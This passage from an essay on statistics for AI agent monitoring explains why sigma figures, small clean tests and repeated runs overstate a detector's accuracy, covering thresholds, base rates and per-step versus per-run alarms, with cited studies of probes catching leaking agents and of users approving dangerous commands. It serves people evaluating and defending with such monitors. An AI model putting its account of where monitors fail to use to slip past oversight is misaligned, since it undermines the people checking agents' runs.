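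The same thing can happen with agent runs. Suppose a detector has a d of 0.5 for single runs, and its developer averages the scores of 100 independent runs before comparing the groups. The SD of the averages is a tenth of the SD of single scores, so the separation becomes 5. This fairly describes a detector that judges runs in batches of 100, with each batch all normal or all anomalous, but it is very misleading for a detector that has to decide whether to stop a single run.

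Franz and von Luxburg argue that many neuroscience studies make the same mistake of inferring accurate classification from a significant difference, but they had the full data only for the study above. For a well-known 1998 study of whether people unconsciously process numbers, they used reaction times from a published histogram to estimate an accuracy of roughly 55%, compared with 52.6% and 54% when participants judged the numbers directly.

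### The five-sigma convention in particle physics

Much of the prestige of "5 sigma" comes from particle physics, where it is the usual standard for claiming a discovery. It is a standard-error figure because it compares an overall effect with the uncertainty in that effect. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) describes the significance as roughly the estimated signal size divided by the SD of the estimated background.

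Suppose known processes should produce 100 collisions of a certain kind. The standard deviation of such a count is roughly its square root, in this case 10, so observing 150 would be an excess of about 5 sigma. With 100 times as much data, the expected count is 10,000 and its standard deviation is 100, so an excess of 500 is also 5 sigma, although it is only 5% of the background instead of 50%. In both cases physicists can conclude that something is producing extra collisions, but they can't tell which collisions are the extra ones. A detector of anomalous runs has to identify the individual runs, which is harder.

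A 5 sigma result corresponds to a p-value of about 1 in 3.5 million. This is the probability that background alone would fluctuate upwards by at least as much as the observed effect. Understanding Uncertainty's *Explaining 5-sigma for the Higgs* describes the common mistake of applying this probability to the explanation instead of the data, which means reading it as the probability that the discovery is a fluke. The probability of a fluke also depends on how plausible the discovery was beforehand and how well the proposed alternative fits the data.

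Lyons illustrates the second point with an experiment in which known physics predicts 1 event, a new theory predicts 10, and physicists observe 10. This is a 5.2 sigma result, and the data are over a million times more probable under the new theory. The physicists then collect ten times as much data, so the predictions become 10 and 100, and they observe 31 events. The result is 5.3 sigma, but 31 is so far below 100 that the data are now about 100 million times more probable under known physics. Neither theory fits the larger dataset well, and the sigma figure measures only how poorly known physics fits.

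A claim about a detector can fail in the same way. If a developer expects a d of 1 and tests 1,250 runs in each group, the difference should be about 25 standard errors from zero. A result of 5 standard errors would be strong evidence that the groups differ, but also that the detector is much worse than the developer expected.

### Searching in many places

The high bar is partly a response to the number of places physicists look. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, trace the bar to a 1968 survey by Arthur Rosenfeld. Physicists then looked for new particles as bumps in histograms, and Rosenfeld estimated that the field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. A fluctuation of at least 4 sigma has a probability of about 1 in 32,000, so chance alone should produce about three a year, along with more than a hundred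 of at least 3 sigma. A fluctuation of at least 5 sigma should appear only about once in 35 years. Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for nearly 5 sigma, and experimenters to treat anything less as a reason to repeat the experiment.

The local p-value is the probability of a fluctuation at least as large as the observed bump at the place where it appeared. The global p-value is the probability of one anywhere in the range searched, so it is larger. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. In the discovery of the Higgs boson, the ATLAS experiment had a local significance of 5.9 sigma. Allowing for all the masses at which the particle might have appeared raised the p-value about a hundredfold and reduced the significance to 5.1 sigma. Smaller excesses often disappear. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) describes a bump that both large experiments at CERN, the European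 particle physics laboratory, saw at the same mass, with significances of 3.9 and 3.4 sigma. It disappeared when they took more data.

A developer looking for signs of anomalous behaviour faces the same problem. Suppose an agent's logs provide 1,000 independent features, none of them related to anomalies. About two will differ between normal and anomalous runs by more than 3.1 standard errors. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, multiplies the p-value by the number of features examined. This would reduce a 5 sigma difference to about 3.4 sigma, and a 3 sigma difference would no longer be significant. Choosing the best of many detectors inflates that detector's result for the same reason.

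The number of places searched can be hard to count. Lyons notes that "elsewhere" might mean any mass the particle could reasonably have, anywhere in the current analysis, or anywhere in the work of the whole collaboration, and asks physicists to state which they used. Machine learning makes counting harder, because a flexible model can fit a chance fluctuation anywhere in the data without its developer listing the possibilities. The standard remedy, according to Grosso and colleagues, is to repeat the whole analysis many times on simulated data that contain only background, and see how often it finds something as striking as the original result. With agent runs, a developer could repeatedly shuffle the labels "normal" and "anomalous", rebuild the detector from scratch and record the gap. This takes a lot of computing if every repetition requires training a new model.

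Grosso and colleagues also treat anomaly detection in physics as a screening tool. It picks out regions of the data for a targeted search, which physicists then run on independent data and hold to the 5 sigma standard.

### What a high sigma cannot rule out

In September 2011 the OPERA experiment announced that neutrinos had apparently travelled faster than light. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reports, from 16,111 events, that neutrinos travelling the 730 km from CERN to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have.

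This figure had a statistical uncertainty of 6.9 nanoseconds, which came from the limited number of neutrinos and would shrink with more data. Its systematic uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds covered possible errors in the equipment and in the distance, which affect every measurement alike and do not average out. The combined uncertainty was 10.1 nanoseconds, so the result was 6.0 sigma. The team declined to interpret it and kept looking for a systematic error they had missed.

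That November they repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses, which let them match each of about 20 neutrinos to the pulse it came from. According to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, this ruled out one possible source of error and did not change the original conclusion. But the new neutrinos were timed with the same faulty system at Gran Sasso.

Checks that winter found that a badly connected optical fibre had delayed the signal to OPERA's master clock by 73 nanoseconds, which made the neutrinos appear early, as Adam and colleagues explain in the revised version of their paper. They had measured the delay along this fibre to within 1 nanosecond in 2006, when the connection was sound. A second fault, a clock that ran slightly fast, partly offset the first. With both corrected, the neutrinos were 6.5 nanoseconds early with a combined uncertainty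 of about 11 nanoseconds, which is consistent with the speed of light. In March 2012, ICARUS, another experiment at Gran Sasso with its own timing system, reported that seven neutrinos from the same beam had arrived on time. By June, four experiments there, including OPERA, agreed that the neutrinos' speed was consistent with that of light.

The 6 sigma calculation was correct for the uncertainties it included, but the loose fibre caused an error ten times the systematic uncertainty. More data would have made the wrong result look stronger. If OPERA had collected enough neutrinos to make the statistical uncertainty negligible, the significance would have risen to 60.7 / 7.4 = 8.2 sigma, and the neutrinos would still have appeared 60.7 nanoseconds early.

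Lyons gives the possibility of such errors as one reason for the 5 sigma convention. If physicists underestimate the dominant systematic uncertainty by a factor of two, a 5 sigma result should be 2.5 sigma, and its p-value should be 20,000 times larger. But he thinks a uniform threshold is a crude way to deal with this. He suggests 3 sigma for a process that established theory predicts and that has no look-elsewhere effect, 7 for gravitational waves, and more than 8 for neutrinos faster than light. With unlimited data, OPERA's result would have passed even the threshold for faster-than-light neutrinos. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* suggests that once physicists have allowed for the look-elsewhere effect, chance stops being the main worry at around 3 sigma, and the remaining question is whether the effect is new physics or an uncontrolled systematic error.

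In a test of an agent detector, any difference between the two groups of runs that is unrelated to anomalous behaviour is the equivalent of a loose fibre. In Zavrak's data, it could be the writing style of the one language model that all the attacks targeted. Collecting ten times as many sessions in the same way would triple the number of standard errors but would not rule out this explanation.

Lyons describes a useful test from his colleague Bob Cousins, which is to calculate what size of systematic error would reduce the result to 5 sigma and judge whether an error that large is plausible. A developer can do something similar by comparing normal runs from two sources, such as two language models or two versions of the logging software. If their average scores differ by 0.2 SDs, a difference of 0.2 SDs between normal and anomalous runs is poor evidence that the detector is picking up anomalous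 behaviour, even if that difference is 5 standard errors from zero.

### Where sigma figures are useful

Sigma figures are compact and have no units. If one detector scores runs from 0 to 100 and another gives the logarithm of a probability, a gap of 40 on the first cannot be compared directly with a gap of 3 on the second. Dividing each gap by the SD of that detector's scores on normal runs puts both on a common scale. If the developers use the same runs and definition of SD, and the score distributions have similar shapes, the detector with the larger d will usually be better.

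Standard errors are the right unit for judging whether a signal exists at all. A researcher might want to know whether a model's activations contain any trace of a prompt injection before spending months on a probe. A difference of 5 standard errors would show that they do, even if d were only 0.2, provided the feature was chosen in advance and the runs were collected under the same conditions. Standard errors also suit comparisons between groups, such as an agent's runs before and after an update, where nobody needs to classify individual runs.

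Weak signals can also add up to a strong one. If a detector sums k independent features with Gaussian scores, each with a separation d of 0.2, the sum has a separation of 0.2 × √k. A hundred such features would give a d of 2 and an AUROC of 0.92. Features of real runs are seldom independent, and positive correlation makes the gain much smaller. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, the same hundred features give a d of only 0.6.

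## How low a false alarm rate the data can support

A few dozen normal runs are enough to estimate roughly the mean and SD of their scores, which is all a developer needs to place a threshold 5 SDs above the mean. Finding out how often normal runs cross that threshold is much harder. The developer can assume a shape for the distribution of scores and calculate the rate, or count false alarms on real normal runs. Counting avoids that assumption but takes a great deal of data to support a low rate.

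### From standard deviations to a false alarm rate

At 5 SDs above the mean, the Gaussian false alarm rate is 2.9 in 10 million, while Cantelli's limit for a distribution of any shape is 3.8%. Many plausible distributions give rates between these two. For example, the Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is symmetrical with a single peak, like the Gaussian, but its tails thin out more slowly, and 0.16% of it lies more than 5 SDs above the mean.

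| Threshold above the normal mean | False alarms, Gaussian | False alarms, Student t (3 degrees of freedom) | False alarms, any shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 SDs | 2.3% | 2.0% | at most 20% |
| 3 SDs | 0.13% | 0.69% | at most 10% |
| 4 SDs | 0.003% | 0.31% | at most 5.9% |
| 5 SDs | 0.00003% | 0.16% | at most 3.8% |

The Gaussian and Student t rates are almost the same at 2 SDs, but at 5 SDs they differ by a factor of more than 5,000. A good fit in the middle of the distribution is therefore weak evidence of a good fit in the tail. In a sample of 1,000 normal runs, we would expect one or two runs more than 3 SDs above the mean under the Gaussian distribution and about seven under the Student t distribution, so the sample would probably reveal the difference there. Beyond 5 SDs, we would expect only 1.6 runs even under the Student t distribution, with a 20% chance of seeing none.

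Cantelli's inequality has a short proof. Measure each score in SDs from the normal mean, so that the scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and choose any positive number u. A run that scores k or more has a value of (score + u)² of at least (k + u)². The average of (score + u)² over all normal runs is 1 + u². If a quantity is never negative, the share of cases in which it reaches some level can't exceed its average divided by that level. So the share of runs that score k or more is at most (1 + u²) / (k + u)². This is smallest when u = 1/k, which gives

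false alarm rate ≤ 1 / (1 + k²)

A distribution reaches this limit exactly at 5 SDs if 25 of every 26 runs score 0.2 SDs below the mean and the remaining run scores 5 SDs above it. This is an odd shape for most data, but an agent that does the same small job 25 times and then one large legitimate export could produce something close to it.

### Why agents' scores may have heavy tails

An agent's normal work is often a mixture of tasks. Suppose 98% of its runs are routine lookups, with Gaussian scores that average 20, and 2% are legitimate audits, which read many more records and have Gaussian scores that average 60. Each group has an SD of 5. The combined scores have a mean of 20.8 and an SD of 7.5, so a threshold 5 SDs above the mean is 58.3. About 63% of audits score higher than this, so the false alarm rate is 1.3%, about 44,000 times the rate expected if all the scores followed a single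 Gaussian. A developer who estimated the mean and SD from 50 runs would have a 36% chance of seeing no audits. The threshold would then be near 45, and the detector would flag almost every audit.

Rare legitimate actions have a similar effect. Restoring a backup or replacing an expired password may happen once in 10,000 runs, and a detector that scores actions by how unfamiliar they are will give both high scores. One such type of action has little effect, but if an agent has 200 types of action this rare, about 2% of its normal runs contain at least one.

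Loops produce long tails even when the task doesn't change. If an agent retries a busy service until a request succeeds, and each attempt has an 80% chance of failing, the number of failures averages 4, with an SD of 4.5. About 0.24% of runs have a failure count more than 5 SDs above the mean, a higher share than for the Student t distribution.

Mathematical guarantees about false alarms can depend on the same assumption. Banerjee and Raju's *CENTRY* (2026) describes a system that estimates the risk from a deployed AI system's data, hardware and models, and raises an alarm when a risk rating exceeds a set budget. They prove that if the threshold corresponds to k SDs above the mean in normal operation, the false alarm rate is at most ½ exp(−k²/2), or 1.9 in a million at 5 SDs. The proof assumes that the system's internal risk estimate is Gaussian and that each value keeps a fixed fraction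 of the previous value's deviation from the mean, plus fresh Gaussian noise. With a Student t tail, the rate at 5 SDs would be about 870 times the bound. Banerjee and Raju describe their assumptions as analytically convenient and recommend measuring the distribution in normal operation for each deployment.

The SD in this theorem is the estimate's SD over a long period. If each value keeps 90% of the previous value's deviation from the mean and adds fresh noise, this long-run SD is 2.3 times the SD of the noise. A developer who mistakenly used the noise SD would set a "5 SD" threshold only 2.2 long-run SDs above the mean, and even a Gaussian estimate would exceed that 1.5% of the time.

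### What zero false alarms proves

Suppose a detector raises no alarms on n independent normal runs. If its true false alarm rate is α, the probability of this result is (1 − α)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of α that makes this probability 5%, because any higher rate would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. Solving for α gives

α = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. At this confidence level, a test with no false alarms in 100 normal runs therefore supports a claim that the false alarm rate is below 3%, but no lower figure.

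The next table gives the number of normal runs needed to support different upper limits on the false alarm rate with 95% confidence. The numbers apply when the developer fixed the threshold before the test. A test with a few false alarms can still support a low limit, but it needs more runs.

| Limit on false alarm rate | Runs needed with no false alarms | Runs needed with one | Runs needed with two |
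|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 2.9 in 10 million (Gaussian 5 sigma) | about 10 million | about 17 million | about 22 million |

A service that handles 10,000 runs a day would need almost three years of normal traffic without a false alarm to support the Gaussian 5 sigma rate directly. People would also have to confirm that the runs were normal, and the agent would have to stay the same throughout. Advani's test of Trajectory Guard had 1,000 normal runs, which is large for this field, but even zero false alarms in 1,000 runs would only support an upper limit of 0.3% on the false alarm rate.

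### Setting a threshold from ranked scores

Developers can use the same reasoning to set the threshold. A common method is to choose the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms on the available normal runs within the limit. With 100 runs and a limit of 5%, this allows five false alarms. But the highest scores in a sample vary by chance, so the true rate at that threshold may be well above 5%.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on simulated Gaussian scores with a separation of 2. They generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each and used each dataset to set a threshold intended to keep the false alarm rate below 5%. Only about half of the thresholds had a true false alarm rate below that limit. Cross-validation, which averaged the false alarm rate over five parts of the data,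 did no better.

Their own method guarantees the limit with a chosen level of confidence, for any detector that gives scores. The developer chooses a limit α on the false alarm rate and an acceptable probability δ of exceeding it, for example 5% for both, and then takes these steps:

1. Split the normal runs at random into two halves. Build the detector with one half and any labelled anomalies, and keep the other half, n runs, for the threshold.
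2. Score the n runs and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank k, calculate the probability v(k) that a threshold at the k-th score would have a true false alarm rate above α.
4. Choose the lowest rank for which v(k) is at most δ, and raise an alarm for any future run that scores above the score at that rank.

The formula for step 3 is

v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

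where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n. To see why, imagine the score that exactly a share α of all normal runs exceed. The threshold is too low only if it falls below this score, which requires at least k of the n runs to score below it. Each run does so with probability 1 − α, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution, the same one that describes repeated tosses of a biased coin. The formula adds up the probabilities of k or more. It makes no assumption about the shape of the scores, and if many scores are tied, v(k) overstates the risk, which errs on the safe side.

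With 100 runs and α and δ both at 5%, v(98) is 12% and v(99) is 3.7%, so the threshold is the 99th score, the second highest. The common method would use the 95th score, which has a 62% chance of giving a false alarm rate above 5%.

A small sample makes the threshold more conservative and the detector less sensitive. The next table assumes Gaussian scores with a separation of 2 and sets both α and δ to 5%. It gives the detection rate at each threshold's average false alarm rate.

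| Normal runs kept for the threshold | Threshold | Average false alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 or fewer | none | – | – |
| 59 | highest score | 1.7% | 45% |
| 100 | second highest | 2.0% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 39th highest | 3.9% | 59% |
| No limit | exact 5% point | 5% | 64% |

With fewer than 59 runs, even a threshold at the highest score has more than a 5% chance of exceeding the false alarm limit. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that if the highest score can't guarantee the limit, no lower score can. The minimum number of runs is the smallest n for which (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. The same condition applies to a clean test, because a threshold at the highest score raises no alarms on the runs that set it. The minimum is 29 runs for an α of 10% and a δ of 5%, and 45 runs for an α of 5% and a δ of 10%. (The text of Tong, Feng and Li's paper swaps these two minimums.) *Tensor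 Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the method with both values at 10% by default, which requires 22 normal cases.

If a developer has fewer normal runs than the minimum, the result should be reported as "no threshold can be certified". Suppose a developer wants a false alarm rate of at most 0.1% and has set aside 500 normal runs. If the threshold is set at the highest of the 500 scores, there is a 61% chance that the false alarm rate exceeds 0.1%. The developer can collect about 2,500 more runs, accept a limit of 0.6%, or accept lower confidence. Setting the threshold above the highest score would reduce false alarms, but calculating by how much requires an assumption about the tail of the score distribution. Normal runs used to build the detector don't count towards the minimum, although more of them may improve the detection rate.

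The method also assumes that the runs labelled normal are normal. If two of the 100 runs are unnoticed anomalies with very high scores, the threshold will be the lower of their scores, and the detector will miss any anomaly that scores less. The false alarm rate stays within the limit, but the detection rate may fall sharply. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) describes a version that allows for mislabelled data by setting the threshold at a lower rank. Its guarantee is weaker, because the probability of exceeding the limit is bounded by δ plus terms that shrink only as the sample grows.

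### Intervals for small tests

Small tests also leave the separation uncertain. Suppose a developer tests ten normal and ten anomalous runs and measures a d of 5. For n₀ normal and n₁ anomalous runs, the usual approximation is

standard error of d = √(1/n₀ + 1/n₁ + d² / (2(n₀ + n₁)))

As *Overcoming the matched-sample bottleneck* explains, part of the variance comes from uncertainty in the difference between the means (1/n₀ + 1/n₁), and the rest from uncertainty in the pooled SD. Here the standard error is √(0.2 + 0.625) = 0.91, so the 95% interval is 5 ± 1.96 × 0.91, or 3.2 to 6.8. Uncertainty in the SD accounts for three quarters of the variance, because ten runs per group give only a rough idea of how widely scores vary.

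*Some Additional Remarks on Statistical Properties of Cohen's d from Linear Regression* (2023) explains how to calculate an exact interval for Gaussian scores with equal spread. The calculation uses the noncentral t distribution, which describes how the measured difference, in standard errors, varies when the true separation is not zero. The lower limit is the true separation that would give a measured d of 5 or more 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the one that would give 5 or less 2.5% of the time. The exact interval runs from about 3.1 to 6.8, so the approximation is adequate here. Measured d also tends to be too high in small samples. A standard correction, which *Multi-study analysis reveals dynamic postprandial biomarkers for metabolic syndrome* uses to combine nutrition trials, would reduce d from 5 to 4.8.

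At a 1% false alarm rate, the detector would miss 19% of anomalies if the true d were 3.2, and almost none if it were 6.8. Narrowing the interval for d to 5 ± 0.5 would take about 127 runs in each group. These figures assume Gaussian scores, and the ten normal runs are far too few to check that assumption. Even if none of those runs triggered an alarm, they would support an upper limit of only 26% on the false alarm rate.

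A confidence interval for a detection rate does not require Gaussian scores, because the number of detections among independent anomalous runs follows a binomial distribution however the scores are distributed. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval excludes only the true rates that would make the observed count surprisingly high or low. In the earlier example, the detector caught 16 of 20 anomalous runs and flagged 5 of 100 normal ones, which gives 95% intervals of 56% to 94% for the detection rate and 1.6% to 11.3% for the false alarm rate.

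Even a perfect test score leaves a wide interval for the false alarm rate. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested a program that looks for unsanctioned AI agents on Windows computers, using evidence such as connections to known language-model services. The program does not judge the agents' behaviour. The test ran 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads, such as installing a software package, five times each. An agent counted as caught if the program detected it in most of its five runs. On that basis, the program caught all 12 agents and flagged none of the harmless workloads.

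The exact 95% interval for the detection rate is 74% to 100%. At a true rate of 74%, the detector would catch all 12 agents about 2.5% of the time. For the nine harmless workloads, the rule for clean tests gives an upper limit of 28% on the false alarm rate. A simpler rule, which flagged any program with an encrypted web connection and a command shell, caught 10 of the 12 agents, with an interval of 52% to 98%, and flagged four of the nine harmless workloads. Canale and Soulis conclude that the test is too small to rank the detectors. They also corrected two of their detector's rules after seeing errors on this same test, so its perfect score overstates its accuracy.

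Error in a detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate also comes from the threshold, which the tester has to estimate from normal runs. *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* (Li and Yu, 2026) shows how this affects the result in randomised experiments, where the control group corresponds to the normal runs. An error in the threshold's false alarm rate shifts the detection rate by that error times the slope of the ROC curve, and good detectors have steep curves at low false alarm rates. For Gaussian scores with a separation of 2, the slope is 3.6 at a false alarm rate of 5%, 14 at 1% and 65 at 0.1%.

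With 1,000 normal runs, the estimated false alarm rate at the 1% point has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Multiplying this by the ROC curve's slope at that point, 14, gives an error of about 4.5 points in a detection rate of 37%. Adding anomalous runs does not reduce this error. With only 100 normal runs, the error in the detection rate is about 14 points. Li and Yu warn that observations far into the tail are too sparse for the usual estimates of the slope, so the calculation itself is doubtful at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

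### Why repeated runs are not independent cases

All the sample sizes above count independent cases. Repeated runs of one task are not independent, because they share the same instructions and tools and often the same mistakes. Banerjee and Raju similarly note that consecutive interactions with an AI system are often dependent, and Tong, Feng and Li list the assumption of independence as a limitation of their method.

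Suppose 5% of legitimate tasks always set off a detector and the other 95% never do. A tester runs ten tasks about 30 times each, 299 runs in total. There is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of the ten tasks sets off the detector, so that all 299 runs are clean. The rule for clean tests would then support an upper limit of 1% on the false alarm rate, although the true rate is 5%. If the tester had used 299 different tasks, the chance of a clean result would have been about 1 in 5 million.

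Real tasks usually fall between these extremes. If a tester runs each task m times and the outcomes of two runs of the same task have a correlation of ρ, then N runs carry about as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 tasks, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 runs are worth about 180. A clean result supports a limit of about 1.6% instead of 0.3%.

Canale and Soulis avoided this mistake by merging the five repeats of each test into a single result. The program missed two of the agents twice each, so it made 56 detections in 60 agent runs. Treating these runs as independent would narrow the interval for the detection rate to 84–98%. The 45 clean runs of harmless workloads would seem to support a false alarm limit of 6.4% instead of 28%, though they represent only nine workloads.

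Repeated runs can mislead when scans start at nearly the same moment in each run, as they did in this study. One agent contacted its language model every ten seconds and closed the connection after five, and the program could detect it only while the connection was open. The program caught this agent in three of five runs with standard user rights and in none of five with administrator rights. The difference came from timing, not from the rights. The program caught the agent only when the third scan began within about 26 seconds of the start, and missed it when the scan began up to a second later. When Canale and Soulis scanned the same agent 40 times at random intervals, the program detected it only 15 times (38%), although the majority rule had counted it as caught.

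The safest approach is to count each task once. A developer can pick one run of each task at random before ranking scores to set a threshold. To estimate the uncertainty in a detection rate, a tester can resample whole tasks, keeping each task's runs together. Tasks may also be related to each other, so a hundred requests that a language model wrote from one template may amount to little more than one independent case.

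Repetition can also inflate the separation, d, because runs of a single task vary less than runs of different tasks. Suppose normal scores have an SD of 3 between runs of one task, the average score varies between tasks with an SD of 15, and an anomaly adds 15 points. On one task d is 5, but over all tasks the SD is √(15² + 3²) = 15.3, so d is about 1. *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (2026) gives an example of very low variation in a comparison of methods for mapping a robot's surroundings. It attributes its d values of 4.6 to 14.9 to tiny SDs (0.0001 to 0.012) rather than to large differences between the methods, and therefore reports the raw differences alongside d.

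## Rare anomalies and repeated chances of a false alarm

A developer can't work out what share of alarms will be real from the false alarm rate alone, even if that rate is well established. This share, the precision, also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases in use that really are anomalous.

### From the base rate to precision

Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs, 100 of which are anomalous, and a detector has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. It flags 95 of the anomalous runs and 9,999 of the 999,900 normal ones, so fewer than 1% of the runs it flags are anomalous.

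In general, let p be the base rate, T the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. Anomalous runs that raise an alarm make up a share pT of all runs, and normal runs that raise one make up (1 − p)F, so

precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

Dividing the real alarms by the false ones gives a simpler form:

real alarms / false alarms = p / (1 − p) × T / F

The developer can usually change only T / F, the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. Raising the detection rate helps very little, since going from 95% to 100% would add only five real alarms in this example. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its current value would remove about 9,000 false alarms.

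If one run in 10,000 is anomalous, the detection rate T must be 9,999 times the false alarm rate F for half of the alarms to be real. With 95% detection, the false alarm rate must be about 1 in 10,500. If scores for normal and anomalous runs are Gaussian with equal spread, the threshold must be 3.73 SDs above the normal mean. For 95% of anomalous runs to pass the threshold, their mean must be another 1.64 SDs above it, so the separation d between the two means must be about 5.4 SDs.

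| Separation d | False alarm rate at 95% detection | False alarms per million runs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8% | 87,700 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.93% | 9,300 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 400 | 19% |
| 5.4 | 0.009% | 87 | 52% |
| 6 | 0.0007% | 7 | 93% |

A large sigma figure can be necessary when anomalies are this rare. A detector with a d of 4 has an AUROC of 0.998, but at this base rate 99 of every 100 alarms are false. The d of 5.4 is enough only if the tails are Gaussian. If normal scores followed the Student t distribution from the previous section, a threshold at 3.73 SDs would flag about 3,700 normal runs instead of 95, and precision would be 2.5%.

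Precision measured on a test set can be misleading for the same reason. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 0.97 to 0.99 for detectors of failed runs, but 144 of the 165 test runs were failures, so flagging every run would have given a precision of 0.87. The paper warns that most flags would be false at realistic failure rates. If 5% of runs failed, even a detector that caught every failure would have a precision of only 34% at the paper's main setting, a false alarm rate of 10%.

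### The base-rate fallacy

People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge what an alarm means. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) gives a medical example. A test gives the correct result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

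Axelsson applied this to software that detects intrusions on a computer network. His example was a small site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting about ten records. Treating every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day and a base rate of 2 in 100,000. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of alarms are real if the software catches every intrusion, and 58% are real if it catches 70%. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the site gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. The anomaly detectors with published results had false alarm rates at least ten times too high for this site.

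He assumed that a security officer could tolerate about half of all alarms being false, and thought even this was generous. He had no experiments on intrusion alarms, so he relied on studies of power station and factory operators, which suggested that most would have stopped trusting the device at that rate.

A study of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now provides some direct evidence. Claude Code can ask its user to approve each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions in which one approval request contained a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used the study to promote an automated replacement for these requests, and the testers had less to lose because they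 were not working on their own projects. But the decline within sessions fits Axelsson's concern about people who see one harmless warning after another.

The arithmetic is the same for agents and networks, but the response to an alarm can differ. Axelsson's site had one security officer, who had other duties. A language model can now read the full record of every flagged run, and a detector can block a single action and let the agent try something else, so a false alarm need not take up anyone's time. It is also harder to decide what to count as one event when monitoring agents. Axelsson admitted that he had partly avoided this problem by setting each event at ten log records.

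### Steps, runs and tasks

The alarm unit is what one alarm is charged to, such as a step, a run or a whole user task. Suppose a detector checks every step of an agent's run and has a false alarm rate of 5% per step. A normal run of ten steps passes without an alarm only if all ten steps do. If false alarms on different steps are independent, the probability of this is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so the detector flags 40% of normal runs. For a rate a per step and m steps, the rate per run is

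1 − (1 − a)ᵐ

Keeping the rate per run at 5% requires a rate per step of 0.5% for ten steps and 0.05% for a hundred.

False alarms within a run are seldom independent, because an unusual but legitimate task can make many steps look suspicious. If 100 normal runs of ten steps each produce 50 false alarms, the false-alarm rate per step is 5%. The share of runs with a false alarm is also 5% if the alarms fall on every step of five runs, but it is 50% if no run has more than one. In general, if the average rate per step is a and each run has m steps, the rate per run is between a and ma (or 100%, if ma is larger), whatever the form of dependence. A detector that raises no more alarms after its first in a run always reaches the upper limit. A developer who knows nothing about the dependence can set the rate per step by dividing the tolerable rate per run by the number of steps, which is safe but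 may be much stricter than necessary.

The base rate also depends on whether it is measured per run or per step. If every run has ten steps, and each of the 100 anomalous runs in the million has one bad step, the base rate is 1 in 10,000 runs but 1 in 100,000 steps. Calculating precision from the base rate for runs and the false alarm rate for steps would overstate it about tenfold.

Whether to measure false alarms per call or per run depends on what an alarm does. If each alarm sends one model call to a reviewer, the rate per call determines the reviewer's workload. If an alarm stops the agent, the relevant rate is the share of harmless runs with at least one alarm. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe meant to catch an agent just before it leaks information. A threshold meant to stop at most one harmless run in 20 flagged 0.1% of the calls in those runs, and it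 caught 10 of 38 leaking runs by their first leak. The paper sets this threshold on whole runs because flags cluster, so the rate per call doesn't determine how many runs would be stopped.

A developer could also require two alarms before stopping a run. In the example with ten independent steps, this would cut the share of normal runs stopped from 40% to 9%. The rule would help much less if false alarms cluster, and it would miss many anomalies that show up in only one step.

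### Calibrating on whole runs

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) shows that a threshold can badly miss its target when developers set it on single steps. The agent in the paper schedules machine maintenance, and the main tests use simulated jet engines. A neural network uses a 30-cycle window of sensor readings to estimate how many cycles an engine has left. An engine's remaining life cannot rise, and it falls by at most one cycle each time the engine completes a cycle. A monitor therefore compares each new estimate with the last k estimates it accepted for that engine, and passes the decision to a person if the difference exceeds a threshold.

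The first threshold came from ranking the scores of individual windows from healthy data, with the aim of escalating 5% of them. With k = 5, the monitor escalated 14.0% of clean windows on the 100 test engines, and on one engine in ten it escalated about a third of the windows or more. Consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 cycles, so they are far from independent. The monitor also leaves rejected estimates out of its history, so after one rejection it compares new estimates with increasingly old ones, which can cause further rejections. Ranking the scores of separate windows does not account for this dependence.

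Their solution was to calibrate on whole engine histories:

1. Run the monitor, exactly as it will operate in use, over the full history of each of m clean engines at every candidate threshold.
2. Record the share of each engine's windows that it escalates. A higher threshold occasionally causes more escalations, so for each candidate take the largest share at that threshold or any higher one.
3. Add up the shares, add 1 for an imaginary engine whose every window is escalated, and divide by m + 1.
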